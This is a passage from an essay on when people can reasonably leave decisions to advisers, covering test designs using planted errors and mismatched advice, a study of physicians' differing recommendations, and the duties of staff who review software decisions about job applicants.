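Randomising real advice is acceptable only where both options are reasonable for the person. It would be wrong to recommend the five-year deal to the man who is moving to Portugal just to see whether he accepts it. A hypothetical decision avoids this problem but gives people less reason to think carefully. One compromise is to use a real decision, explain the experiment before anyone signs anything, and let people choose again.

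### When it is reasonable to leave it to the adviser

Some people follow advice because they have good reason to think the adviser knows better. Someone who always follows it for that reason would catch no planted errors, and her choices would match every randomised recommendation, so both tests would classify her as endorsing. That result would describe her behaviour accurately, but it wouldn't show that she had made a mistake.

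Delegating is more reasonable when the adviser has a good record on similar questions, the person can undo the decision, and checking would take more effort than it is worth. It also matters whether she chose to delegate. An adviser can ask at the start whether she wants to compare the options herself or get a recommendation, and the record can include her answer.

An adviser's expertise covers the facts better than the trade-offs. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, surveyed American primary care physicians about choices between a better chance of survival and fewer side effects. In a scenario about avian influenza, 62.9% chose the option with the higher death rate for themselves, but only 48.5% recommended it to a patient. The physicians had the same information and training, but they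 weighed death against side effects differently depending on whom they were choosing for. A patient who leaves the whole decision to a physician gets one of those weightings without knowing which. She can avoid this by stating her priorities before asking for a recommendation.

Researchers can use mismatched advice to test whether someone has delegated in this more careful way. In a hypothetical session, a person says he is moving in two years, and the adviser recommends the five-year deal while clearly stating the exit charge. If he has left only the calculations to the adviser, he should object, because the advice contradicts what he asked for. If he accepts, he may have left his aims to the adviser too, stopped reading, or changed his plans. A researcher would have to ask him which. The arithmetic for planted errors applies here too, but few people would sit through 20 mortgage sessions,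 so the test is better suited to comparing groups or advisers than to judging one person.

Officials and managers who review decisions about others have much less freedom to delegate. If a recruiter passes on the software's verdicts unread, her employer can't present her as the human who took part, even if she is right that the software judges applicants better than she does. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that human assessors have biases too. In the UK, the employer can let the software decide within the limits of the Act, but it then has to tell applicants about the decision, let them contest it and give them access to a person who can intervene.
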